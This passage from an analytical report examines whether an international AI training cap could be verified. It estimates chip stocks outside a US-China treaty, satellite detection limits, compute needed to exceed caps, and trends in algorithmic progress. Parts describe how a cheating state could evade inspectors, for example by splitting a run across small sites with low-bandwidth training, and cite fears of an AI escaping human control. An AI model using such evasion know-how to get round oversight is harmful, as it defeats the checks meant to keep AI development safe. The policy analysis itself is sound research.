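Smuggled chips are the exception, because their sales records are false and their owners may not want to explain how they got them. Epoch AI's total for Chinese owners leaves these chips out, so most of the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents that were smuggled are presumably among the 3.36 million, making up about a fifth of that group.

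Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million H100-equivalents to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figure rests on a judgement about how much of the 4.5 million could be traced. It is close to the smuggling estimate, which makes it plausible but doesn't confirm it, because both estimates start from Epoch AI's data.

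The limit also has a gap, because a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had found contained only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI has since raised its coverage to 46 percent, but Liang reports that only three of the 60 largest sites are in China, so most Chinese compute is at sites that are not on any public list. A government that meant to cheat could therefore use chips whose owner is known, and the hidden cluster could in theory be larger than a million.

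Sales records would make it risky to underreport chips. If a company bought 500,000 chips and declared 450,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 50,000. Nvidia found a gap of about that size at Megaspeed but did not learn where the missing chips had gone.

### From paper to fact

Undeclared chips reduce coverage in proportion to the size of the coalition:

Outside in fact = holdouts' chips + undeclared fraction × parties' chips

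Nobody knows the fraction, so the table tries three values on the stock of 39 million:

| Undeclared fraction of parties' chips | Outside a treaty between the United States and China | Outside a treaty that every state joined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 million | 0 |
| 1% | 7.3 million | 0.4 million |
| 5% | 8.6 million | 2.0 million |

Under a treaty between only the United States and China, chips in non-member states would account for far more of the uncovered compute than chips the two members hid. The two amounts would be equal only if the United States and China concealed about 22 percent of their chips. As more states join, undeclared chips make up a larger share of the uncovered compute, and in a universal treaty they make up all of it.

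If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, about a million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by September 2026. If they all stayed undeclared, coverage by the United States and China would fall from 82 percent to about 79 percent, or to 77 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, and buyers with nothing to fear from Beijing might well register them.

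### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a cap into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding undeclared chips. They expect monitoring and tracking to stay workable even for small facilities, because so few companies make the chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail as facilities get smaller. If tracking works, though, inspectors have to search only once, when a country joins.

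Their main finding is that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable from outside if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and the smallest look like ordinary buildings. There are also many more of them to search. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100s, at 335 to 1,325, and the number of sites a hundredth of that size at 10,000 to 30,000.

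Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that little evidence supports the figure of 10,000. It rests on one public study, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They point out that this shows data centers above that size can be detected, but doesn't show that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, and informants and sales records could reveal sites that satellites would miss.

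Deliberate concealment would lower the share of compute covered. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They call the range very uncertain and say that concealment needs more investigation.

The limit also depends more on electric power than on computing capacity. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 8 megawatts, so a site of that capacity already falls slightly below the 10 megawatts at which the program was reliable.

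Koopmanschap and Barten considered only AI chips, not the graphics cards in ordinary computers. They also did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. About four fifths of the world's AI compute is in those two countries, and each would have the strongest reason to doubt the other.

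## How small a remainder could break a training cap

Chips outside a treaty can undermine a training cap in three ways. A holdout can train a model above the limit, which takes surprisingly few chips. It can train a better model than any the parties already have, which takes more chips and also skilled people. Or the parties can leave because they suspect cheating, even if nobody is cheating.

### The chips needed for one run

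The number of chips needed to reach a cap in a given time is:

N = C ÷ (r × T)

C is the cap in FLOP, r is the useful FLOP/s that each H100-equivalent delivers during training, and T is the time allowed in seconds. A reasonable value for r is 10^15, about half the H100's rated 8-bit speed. One chip then performs about 3.156 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, and the proposed caps take:

10^24 ÷ (3.156 × 10^22) ≈ 32 H100-equivalents

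10^25 ÷ (3.156 × 10^22) ≈ 317 H100-equivalents

10^27 ÷ (3.156 × 10^22) ≈ 31,700 H100-equivalents

Even the largest of these numbers is 0.16 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and 0.08 percent of the 39 million projected for September 2026. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion.

Scher and colleagues give their own running times for the lowest cap, also assuming 8-bit numbers and half speed. The formula matches them to within about 1 percent, apart from rounding:

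| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Days to 10^24 FLOP, by the formula | Days according to Scher and colleagues | When inspectors should have found all clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.1 | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.2 | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 11.7 | day 10 |
| 100 | 116 | 116.9 | day 100 |
| 16 | 723 | 730.7 | year 2 |

The last column comes from the draft's timetable for finding existing chips. For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first complete a forbidden run. The timetable still leaves gaps, because a cluster of 9,000 chips could finish in about 31 hours but might stay unregistered until day 10. It also doesn't cover holdouts, which have no duty to register anything.

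### Slower chips and shorter deadlines

The value of r could easily be lower. An H100 training with 16-bit numbers at half its rated speed gives an r of about 5 × 10^14. Poor software or slow connections between chips could reduce that to 2 × 10^14, about a fifth of the rated speed.

| Useful FLOP/s per chip | Chips for 10^24 in a year | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^27 | Last figure as a share of 39 million |
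|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 32 | 317 | 31,700 | 0.08% |
| 5 × 10^14 | 63 | 634 | 63,400 | 0.16% |
| 2 × 10^14 | 158 | 1,580 | 158,000 | 0.41% |

A cluster running at the lowest speed in the table therefore needs five times as many chips as one running at the highest speed to finish in the same time. This makes little difference at the lower caps. One standard Nvidia unit of 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 180 H100s, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 64 days at the highest speed and in 10 or 11 months at the lowest.

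The time allowed matters more, because a treaty can influence it. A holdout that trains openly can continue until other governments stop it. If the parties could reliably stop a forbidden run within 30 days, the number of chips needed to break a cap would rise about twelvefold, to 386 for the lowest cap and 386,000 for the highest. But developers regularly save partly trained weights, so they could resume a stopped run later on other chips.

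### Is high coverage enough?

If a treaty covered 99 percent of the 2026 stock, 390,000 H100-equivalents would remain outside it. A single developer that controlled them all and could use them together would reach 10^27 FLOP in 30 days, 10^25 in about seven hours and 10^24 in 43 minutes. Even 99.9 percent coverage would leave 39,000, enough to reach the highest caps within a year. A treaty would need to cover 99.9999 percent of the stock to rule out a one-year run at 10^24 FLOP by coverage alone.

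Yet 99 percent sounds like success, and there is a reasonable argument behind that impression:

1. More training computation generally produces a more capable model.
2. A group with 1 percent of the world's chips can do only about 1 percent of the world's computation.
3. A model is dangerous only if it is close to the best that others have, or better.
4. So a treaty that covers 99 percent of the chips has removed nearly all the danger.

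The first premise is roughly true if algorithms and data stay the same. The second is true but misleading, because nobody puts all the world's chips into one training run. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips sold by the end of that year could perform about 6.4 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, over a thousand times as much. A developer that used 1 percent of those chips for nothing else for a year could do a run about 13 times as large as the largest of 2025.

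Whether the third premise holds depends on the danger one fears. If the danger is that one country's AI gives it a military lead, it is right to compare that AI with other countries' models, although a cap stops the parties from staying ahead. Scher and colleagues fear an AI that escapes everyone's control, which would be just as dangerous however many monitored chips the world had. In their view, a government's safety depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total.

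They make this point in reply to a narrower objection. A critic might say that inspectors needn't look for old chips, because new ones will soon make up most of the world's stock. Suppose 390,000 chips are outside the rules and the world's stock doubles, with every new chip under inspection. Coverage rises from 99 to 99.5 percent, but the uninspected chips can still perform 10^27 FLOP in 30 days. The reply seems right for any danger that begins at a fixed amount of computation.

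Exceeding a cap is not the same as causing a disaster, though. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was already above the lowest cap and did no such harm. It is more useful to ask how far past the cap a given number of chips could go in a year:

| Chips outside the rules | H100-equivalents | Largest run in a year, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The largest cluster that the Scher draft leaves undeclared | 16 | 5 × 10^23 |
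| A site near the limit of satellite detection | 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Huawei's data center at Horinger | 81,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| One percent of the September 2026 stock | 390,000 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia | 584,000 | 1.8 × 10^28 |

A single site near the limit of detection could do a training run more than half as large as the biggest runs of 2025. Nusajaya could do one about 37 times as large as those, if one developer could use the whole campus. These figures assume 8-bit training at half speed, which Huawei's chips may not achieve.

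### Whether scattered chips can work on one run

The formula treats all the chips as one cluster. This hardly matters for the lower caps, since 317 H100-equivalents fit into two standard Nvidia units. It does matter for the highest caps, and for anyone who would spread the chips across many small sites to avoid detection by satellite.

Distance is a problem because the chips must keep their copies of the model synchronized. For example, a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, with about 120 billion 16-bit weights, might train at several sites connected at 25 gigabits per second. The Scher draft automatically counts separate machines as one cluster if their connection is faster than that.

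120 × 10^9 × 16 bits = 1.92 × 10^12 bits

1.92 × 10^12 ÷ (25 × 10^9 bits per second) ≈ 77 seconds each way

If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites then spend 154 seconds exchanging results, the chips sit idle 94 percent of the time. If each site instead works alone for 100 steps before the sites combine their results, the exchange follows 1,000 seconds of work, and the idle time falls to 13 percent. The model may learn a little less from the same computation, but a developer with plenty of time can accept that.

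Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training as one trend that will make a given cap harder to maintain, since it would let a run use smaller facilities and even consumer graphics cards. The Scher draft would ban research into such training. The ban could slow further progress among the parties, but it would not bind holdouts or erase what researchers have already published.

The draft also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a cluster within the limit could ordinarily train a model of up to about 80 billion weights. A model of 120 billion weights would need about 1,900 gigabytes. Developers can get around the memory limit by storing numbers less precisely or splitting the model between sites, but both make training slower or harder.

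With good low-bandwidth training methods, 20 undeclared clusters of 16 chips each could together reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about 2,000 such clusters, and it is hard to imagine anyone running that many secret sites. Four sites of 8,000 chips each, which is about the same number of chips in total, are much more plausible.

This weakens one of the more encouraging results about enforcement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody deliberately conceals a site. Putting that number into the formula gives the lowest cap that passes their test:

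10,000 × 3.156 × 10^22 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a run of one year

By this test, inspectors could enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP but not one of 10^24 or 10^25. If a violator can spread a run over four sites, no site has to exceed 10,000, and inspectors could not enforce the highest caps either. They might still catch such a project by other means, since discovering any of the four sites could expose it.

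Most holdouts would not need any of this, because a government that has not joined can put its chips in one building and train openly.

### People, data and open weights

Producing a model takes skilled staff as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget. Among papers on Chinese models, the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 contributors, the Qwen3 paper 177 and the Kimi K2 paper 168.

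So a competent team is small enough for a rich country to hire. Author lists leave out many of the people who build and run the clusters, but those skills are more common. A cap would also put experienced researchers out of work just when holdouts wanted to hire them. Scher and colleagues suggest paying these researchers to do something else, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists through a centre founded in 1994. Few rich employers were competing for the Soviet scientists, so keeping AI researchers at home would probably cost much more.

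Data is a smaller obstacle for an ordinary model than for a leading one. Anyone can collect text from the web, and existing models can write more. The leading companies also train their models to solve problems using large collections of practice tasks, and they tune their code to particular chips. These tasks and code are harder to copy, and scientific papers rarely include either.

A holdout can avoid most of this work by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download for free. Training gpt-oss-120B took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep about 158 H100-equivalents busy for a year. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025 and note that developers have released the weights of many. They accept that nobody can take the released models back, so they try to prevent large modifications with the cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

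The limit on post-training is the easiest to break. Three or four H100s would reach it in a year, and 16 would reach it in 73 days. The draft doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster that small. The extra training would take only 2 percent of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues worry that a new method might get much more out of a small amount of post-training, possibly with little warning.

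Counting FLOP understates how much open weights help a holdout catch up. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is a tiny part of the roughly 2 × 10^27 that the largest models of 2026 may have taken. Yet DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was near the state of the art in August 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. A developer who starts from such a model gets most of the abilities with a small fraction of the computation.

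### How soon a holdout could overtake the parties

A cap leaves the parties' existing models in use, so a holdout would have to train a model with far more than 10^24 FLOP to overtake them. Its model would need to be as good as the largest models of the day. Training one with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 63,000 H100-equivalents for a year or 250,000 for three months.

China could manage this as a holdout, since it has about 3.2 million. Horinger alone would take only nine or ten months if its chips performed as rated. Whoever controlled Nusajaya could do it in 40 days, or 80 with 16-bit numbers. Hardware would therefore not be the main delay for a determined holdout, and estimates of catch-up time mostly measure how far behind its developers are.

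Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause without China could last around six months, based on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's comparison of countries' best models. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) put the gap between American and Chinese models at three to six months in May of that year, so six months looks slightly high. Both estimates describe the gap while everybody was racing, and a pause would change those conditions.

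A training cap could slow Chinese developers, because they could no longer learn from each new American model. The US government could also stop them from renting chips from American companies. But American researchers might move, and a Chinese company that saw a chance to lead might spend far more. None of this seems likely to turn six months into several years.

The estimate of a couple of years for a joint American and Chinese pause is harder to judge. In the data behind Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the training computation as of August 2026. Poleg added up Epoch AI's estimates for notable models and, when a model had developers in several countries, split its computation equally among those countries. The totals leave out models without a published estimate.

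This is good evidence that no third country was training at the scale of the leaders, but much weaker evidence about who could exceed a cap, because a few enormous runs dominate the total. If training one year's models took 10^28 FLOP in total and the rest of the world accounted for 1 percent of that, its developers would have used 10^26 FLOP, enough for a hundred runs at the lowest cap.

One can also turn two years into computation. The training behind top models has grown about 4.5 times a year, so a developer two years behind uses about a twentieth as much:

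4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20

2 × 10^27 ÷ 20 = 10^26 FLOP

A company elsewhere that had trained at 10^26 FLOP by late 2026 would fit the two-year estimate. But countries outside the United States and China host about 7 million H100-equivalents, so such a company could jump to 2 × 10^27 FLOP without waiting for its country to buy more chips. It would first have to get control of those chips, since American companies own perhaps half of them. It could also start from the latest Chinese open-weight model as soon as the pause began. Two years therefore looks more like an upper estimate for a well-funded holdout, though it seems reasonable for a country that has to build a team from nothing.

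A developer outside the cap that caught up with the parties' models would still have to get from there to superhuman AI. The parties would have time to respond if that took ten years, but it might take much less if existing models could do most of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models weren't obviously good enough for that, but models have improved a great deal since.

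### When suspicion is enough

Parties could also abandon the treaty without any holdout training anything. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this could undermine the whole agreement. Each government would have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the treaty and racing again, and it would decide based on how many hidden chips it believes exist rather than the actual number.

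The draft addresses this by giving both countries extensive information. Each would run its own intelligence effort, and the treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learned. A party could also request challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country.

These inspections have a serious weakness, because they need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, which might be deterrent enough. But a government that wanted to protect an ordinary military secret would also have to veto, and its rival couldn't tell whether it was hiding that or a violation of the cap.

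Scher and colleagues also mention stronger ways to reassure a partner who fears a sudden exit. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or put important clusters in third countries that could seize them. Their draft includes neither measure. A remotely operated switch would be a tempting target for anyone wanting to cripple a rival's economy.

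### Plan A and the hidden 1.5 percent

The most detailed public attempt to estimate how much hidden compute a treaty could tolerate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centers, and their cooperation delays superhuman AI from 2030 to 2040.

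Unlike a training cap, Plan A lets AI keep improving. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. They stop raising it for about ten years once models reach the level of the most gifted people. The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and assume that a cheating government hides the other 1.5 percent.

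The size of a 1.5 percent remainder depends greatly on whether it is a share of China's chips or the world's. On the estimates for September 2026, 1.5 percent of the chips in China would be about 48,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of the world's would be 585,000. Alexander describes the hidden part as a share of the cheating country's own compute. The scenario's supporting analysis uses the world's stock and gives a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of it that China could divert without clear evidence reaching the United States.

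In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the formula, it could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in 23 days. But the planners think it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The world in the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research, which is about 200 times as many as the hidden project has.

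The planners estimate that a secret project would need a decade, whereas open projects would have finished in about a year without the deal. By a rough calculation, if one year's work remained for 100 million chips and progress depended on computation alone, 500,000 chips would need 200 years. The planners must therefore already be assuming that better algorithms would help the secret project a lot.

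Critics disagree most about how much help a secret project would get. Plan A would make the leading developers publish their research, so a secret project could read about every new method. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argues that limits on giant data centers will fail if somebody publishes an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. This critic would rather restrict the spread of research. A defender of the plan answers that it includes serious efforts to slow such progress.

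Another participant points out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories and one of the laboratories found a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know the algorithm and could run it in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government was too frightened to use it, even knowing the other could. Governments might be that frightened, but this would require much more of them than signing an agreement they can check.

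The planners' case that cheating would not pay rests partly on the odds. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project wins in this scenario below 10 percent, since it has to stay hidden as well as make fast progress, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. That conclusion needs an assumption about the stakes. At a 10 percent chance of success, cheating pays on average if winning is worth more than nine times what failure costs:

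0.1 × gain > 0.9 × loss

gain > 9 × loss

A government that thought the winner would dominate the world might accept those odds. One reader on the group's blog makes the related objection that China could benefit even from a covert project that failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime. But the agreement would slow American developers whether or not China cheated, so the slowdown gives China a reason to sign but no reason to risk a secret project.

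Alexander gives two other reasons to finish within a few decades. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make hidden projects too easy, and agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two and a half years before the United States withdrew. Neither ended because inspectors found a secret stockpile, so a training cap could also collapse even if its coverage were perfect.

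Plan A treats other countries as almost irrelevant. Alexander writes that bringing them in isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That fits Poleg's figures on who trains large models, but not the 7 million H100-equivalents those countries host. A holdout with a few hundred thousand chips may well stay behind while the two leaders keep advancing, but if a fixed cap held the leaders back, it would only have to keep advancing to catch up.

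The same reasoning applies to the alternatives that critics prefer. One participant in the discussion favours restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this might provide 15 to 30 more years. Another option, Plan S, is a much longer halt. In either case, the parties would have fewer chips or weaker models with which to outpace a cheat. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A, but might gain a real strategic advantage under a version of Plan S that dismantles the chip industry.

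## How the shares would change after an agreement

The share of compute a treaty covers would start to change as soon as it took effect, because the parties would keep buying chips while the holdouts' chips aged. Better training methods would also let a holdout do more with each chip. Some of these changes would raise the percentage of compute under the treaty without reducing the amount outside it.

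### A smaller share of the same size

A treaty between the United States and China would leave out 18 percent of the world's stock, or 7.0 million of 39 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that the parties stop all sales to holdouts and that their own stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, close to the recent rate for the whole world:

Parties: 32.0 million × 2.5 = 80 million

Holdouts: 7.0 million, as before

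Holdouts' share: 7.0 ÷ 87 ≈ 8 percent

If the parties' stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year and the holdouts' stays the same, coverage rises from 82 to 92 percent. After three years at that pace, the holdouts' share would be only 1.4 percent, but they would still have over 200 times the number of chips needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. The parties' stock may grow more slowly than this, because they would want fewer chips once they could no longer train large models.

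If the treaty also halts chip production, neither side's stock grows and the holdouts keep their 18 percent. This result is worse by percentage but probably safer, because there are no new chips to smuggle and a party that leaves the treaty has fewer chips to take with it. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place, partly to make their plan politically acceptable, and they acknowledge that a defector could move quickly as a result. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories.

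A real embargo would leak. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, about 3.6 percent of the roughly 13.5 million sold worldwide that year. If the same fraction of the parties' 48 million new chips reached holdouts, the sum would be:

0.036 × 48 million ≈ 1.7 million

7.0 million + 1.7 million = 8.7 million, or 10 percent of 87 million

The holdouts' share would fall by almost half even though their stock would grow by a quarter. This case is pessimistic because a treaty would track new chips from the factory, which American export controls did not do.

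Holdouts could also stockpile before an embargo began, as Chinese firms did with high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in that month. Treaty negotiations would give buyers much more warning than the controls did.

### How long old chips last

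Without new deliveries, the holdouts' stock would slowly shrink. David Bader, a professor of data science, estimates in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. At that rate, 7.0 million H100-equivalents would fall to 4.4 million after five years and 2.7 million after ten. The stock would take 57 years to fall to 31,700, which is enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year.

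The true rate could be lower. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years, which implies that fewer than 2 percent failed each year. After six years, survival in that section ranged from above 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. The warmest positions therefore lost about 8 percent of their GPUs a year, close to Bader's figure. Today's chips draw more power than Titan's and may wear out faster.

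Companies often replace chips well before they break. Cloud companies used to assume that chips would last about six years, according to AFP (2025), but critics now consider that too long. Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months and then for running finished models for another five years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output.

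These commercial limits would hardly apply to a government under embargo. It couldn't buy newer chips, and if it badly wanted a forbidden model, it would run the old ones at a loss. Early retirement of chips is more of a problem in member states, because if companies there replaced millions of chips every few years, inspectors would have to make sure the old ones didn't end up with a holdout.

### The same chips, better methods

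Better training methods would probably more than make up for chips wearing out. Ho, Rahman and colleagues (2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is the roughly threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites, and the study's 95 percent interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. At the threefold rate, the holdouts' 7.0 million chips could do after two years what 63 million could do when the treaty began, which is more chips than the whole world had then. Losing 9 percent of the chips each year would only reduce the yearly gain from threefold to 2.7-fold.

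The same trend makes hidden sites harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The Scher draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100s go undeclared. To keep limiting capability as tightly, the treaty would have to lower that maximum to five H100s after one year and to less than one after three.

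Estimates from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, but most put the fall at threefold a year or faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a rate of about threefold, but bases it on the falling price of running open models, not on training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and finds falls of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Its authors call this method quite unreliable. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, now puts the rate at around tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. His new figure includes post-training, which the old one left out.

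The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least computation that any developer has used to match a given benchmark score, and finds that this falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. Its overall estimate is 20-fold, with a range of twofold to 200-fold. A commenter on the post pointed out that the results for individual scores differ by a factor of thousands, which suggests that the method is unreliable. But the commenter's own forecast for one score was a fall of about 13-fold in a year, which is fairly close to the post's overall estimate.

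This measure is in one way the most relevant, because a holdout would be trying to catch up. But developers catch up quickly partly by training on the output of stronger models, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities using 3 percent of the computation. A holdout could use distillation to match the parties' existing models with little computation. Once it had matched them, though, it would have no stronger models to learn from if a cap stopped the parties from making better ones.

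There is also evidence for much slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs retrained at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in tiny training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from making training runs bigger, in which case progress would slow if runs stopped growing. This evidence is limited because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

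*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, from the same research group, looks at a public contest to train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. The methods there imply a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold including better data.

The table applies four of these rates to a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Who estimates it | FLOP needed after three years | H100-equivalents for a one-year run |
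|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7,700 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1,170 |
| 10-fold | Ho, 2026 | 10^24 | 32 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.25 × 10^23 | 4 |

Even at the slowest rate, within three years the run would fit in a site with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. At tenfold a year, a model that exceeds the highest proposed cap today would fall within the lowest one.

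All four rows assume that research continues at its present pace. A treaty might slow it down, but a cap on training would probably not be enough to do so. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in two leading models and found that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. That count treats every innovation as equally important, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to two large changes. A cap might prevent the next large change, or at least prevent anyone from noticing its value.

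Scher, Barnett and colleagues would therefore also ban much of the research. They worry more about sudden jumps than about the average rate of progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in a single step.

### Who can cut off the supply

The few firms that an embargo would rely on are in four countries:

| Step | Main firms | Country |
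|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Making the advanced logic | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Packaging logic and memory together | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| | Micron | United States |
| Making extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

A leading chip depends on every manufacturing step in the table, so a refusal at any step could eventually stop production. Some refusals would work much faster than others. If TSMC stopped packaging chips, or the three memory makers stopped deliveries, output would end once stocks of parts ran out. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep running, but nobody could build new ones to the same standard.

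Taiwan therefore has to be in the treaty, whatever its legal status. Otherwise TSMC could lawfully make chips for any holdout that sent it a design. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. That would give the other parties some leverage, though it might take years to have much effect. South Korea is nearly as important because two of the three memory makers are there. The Netherlands matters most if the treaty is meant to last for decades, because a holdout with Dutch machines could eventually build its own chip factories.

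These three would carry little weight in a table of coverage, which includes only the chips each country hosts. In such a table, losing Malaysia would look worse than losing the Netherlands.

Memory and packaging are also the best places to count new chips. According to Epoch AI, the four American designers in the table used 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging as capacity expanded in 2025, and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of that year. They used only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. A treaty could therefore halt AI chip production at the memory or packaging stage without halting phone production.

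An embargo on holdouts would cost these suppliers little while chips are scarce, because parties to the agreement would buy whatever the holdouts could not. The memory makers have effectively sold out, with shortages likely through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Halting production altogether would cost the suppliers far more. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, and memory made up about two thirds of their spending by the end of the year, so South Korea would have good reason to resist.

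An outsider would struggle to replace these suppliers in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a hidden factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be so large and complex. Such a factory would become more feasible as the computation needed for a dangerous model fell, since weaker chips would be enough. China is the only likely holdout with a substantial AI chip industry. Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's, but it would still let China's stock of chips grow under an embargo.

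### Forecasts to 2031

Europe 2031, a project on the continent's future in AI, has published the most detailed forecast of regional shares. Its default scenario assumes that companies build most of the data centers they have announced. In an alternative, Europe sets out to triple its share:

| Region | Share in 2031, default | Share in 2031, ambitious Europe |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
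| China | 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | just over 5% | 15% |
| Everywhere else | 11% | slightly under 11% |
| United States and China together | about 84% | about 74% |

In the default scenario, a treaty between the United States and China would cover almost the same share of world AI compute as the 82 percent it would cover today. In the alternative, that share would fall by about eight points, so Europe's membership would matter more if Europe succeeded in attracting chips.

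The absolute numbers change far more. Europe 2031 expects the world's AI data centers to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031:

Outside the treaty in early 2026: 0.18 × 30 GW ≈ 5 GW

Outside it in 2031: 0.16 × 370 GW ≈ 59 GW

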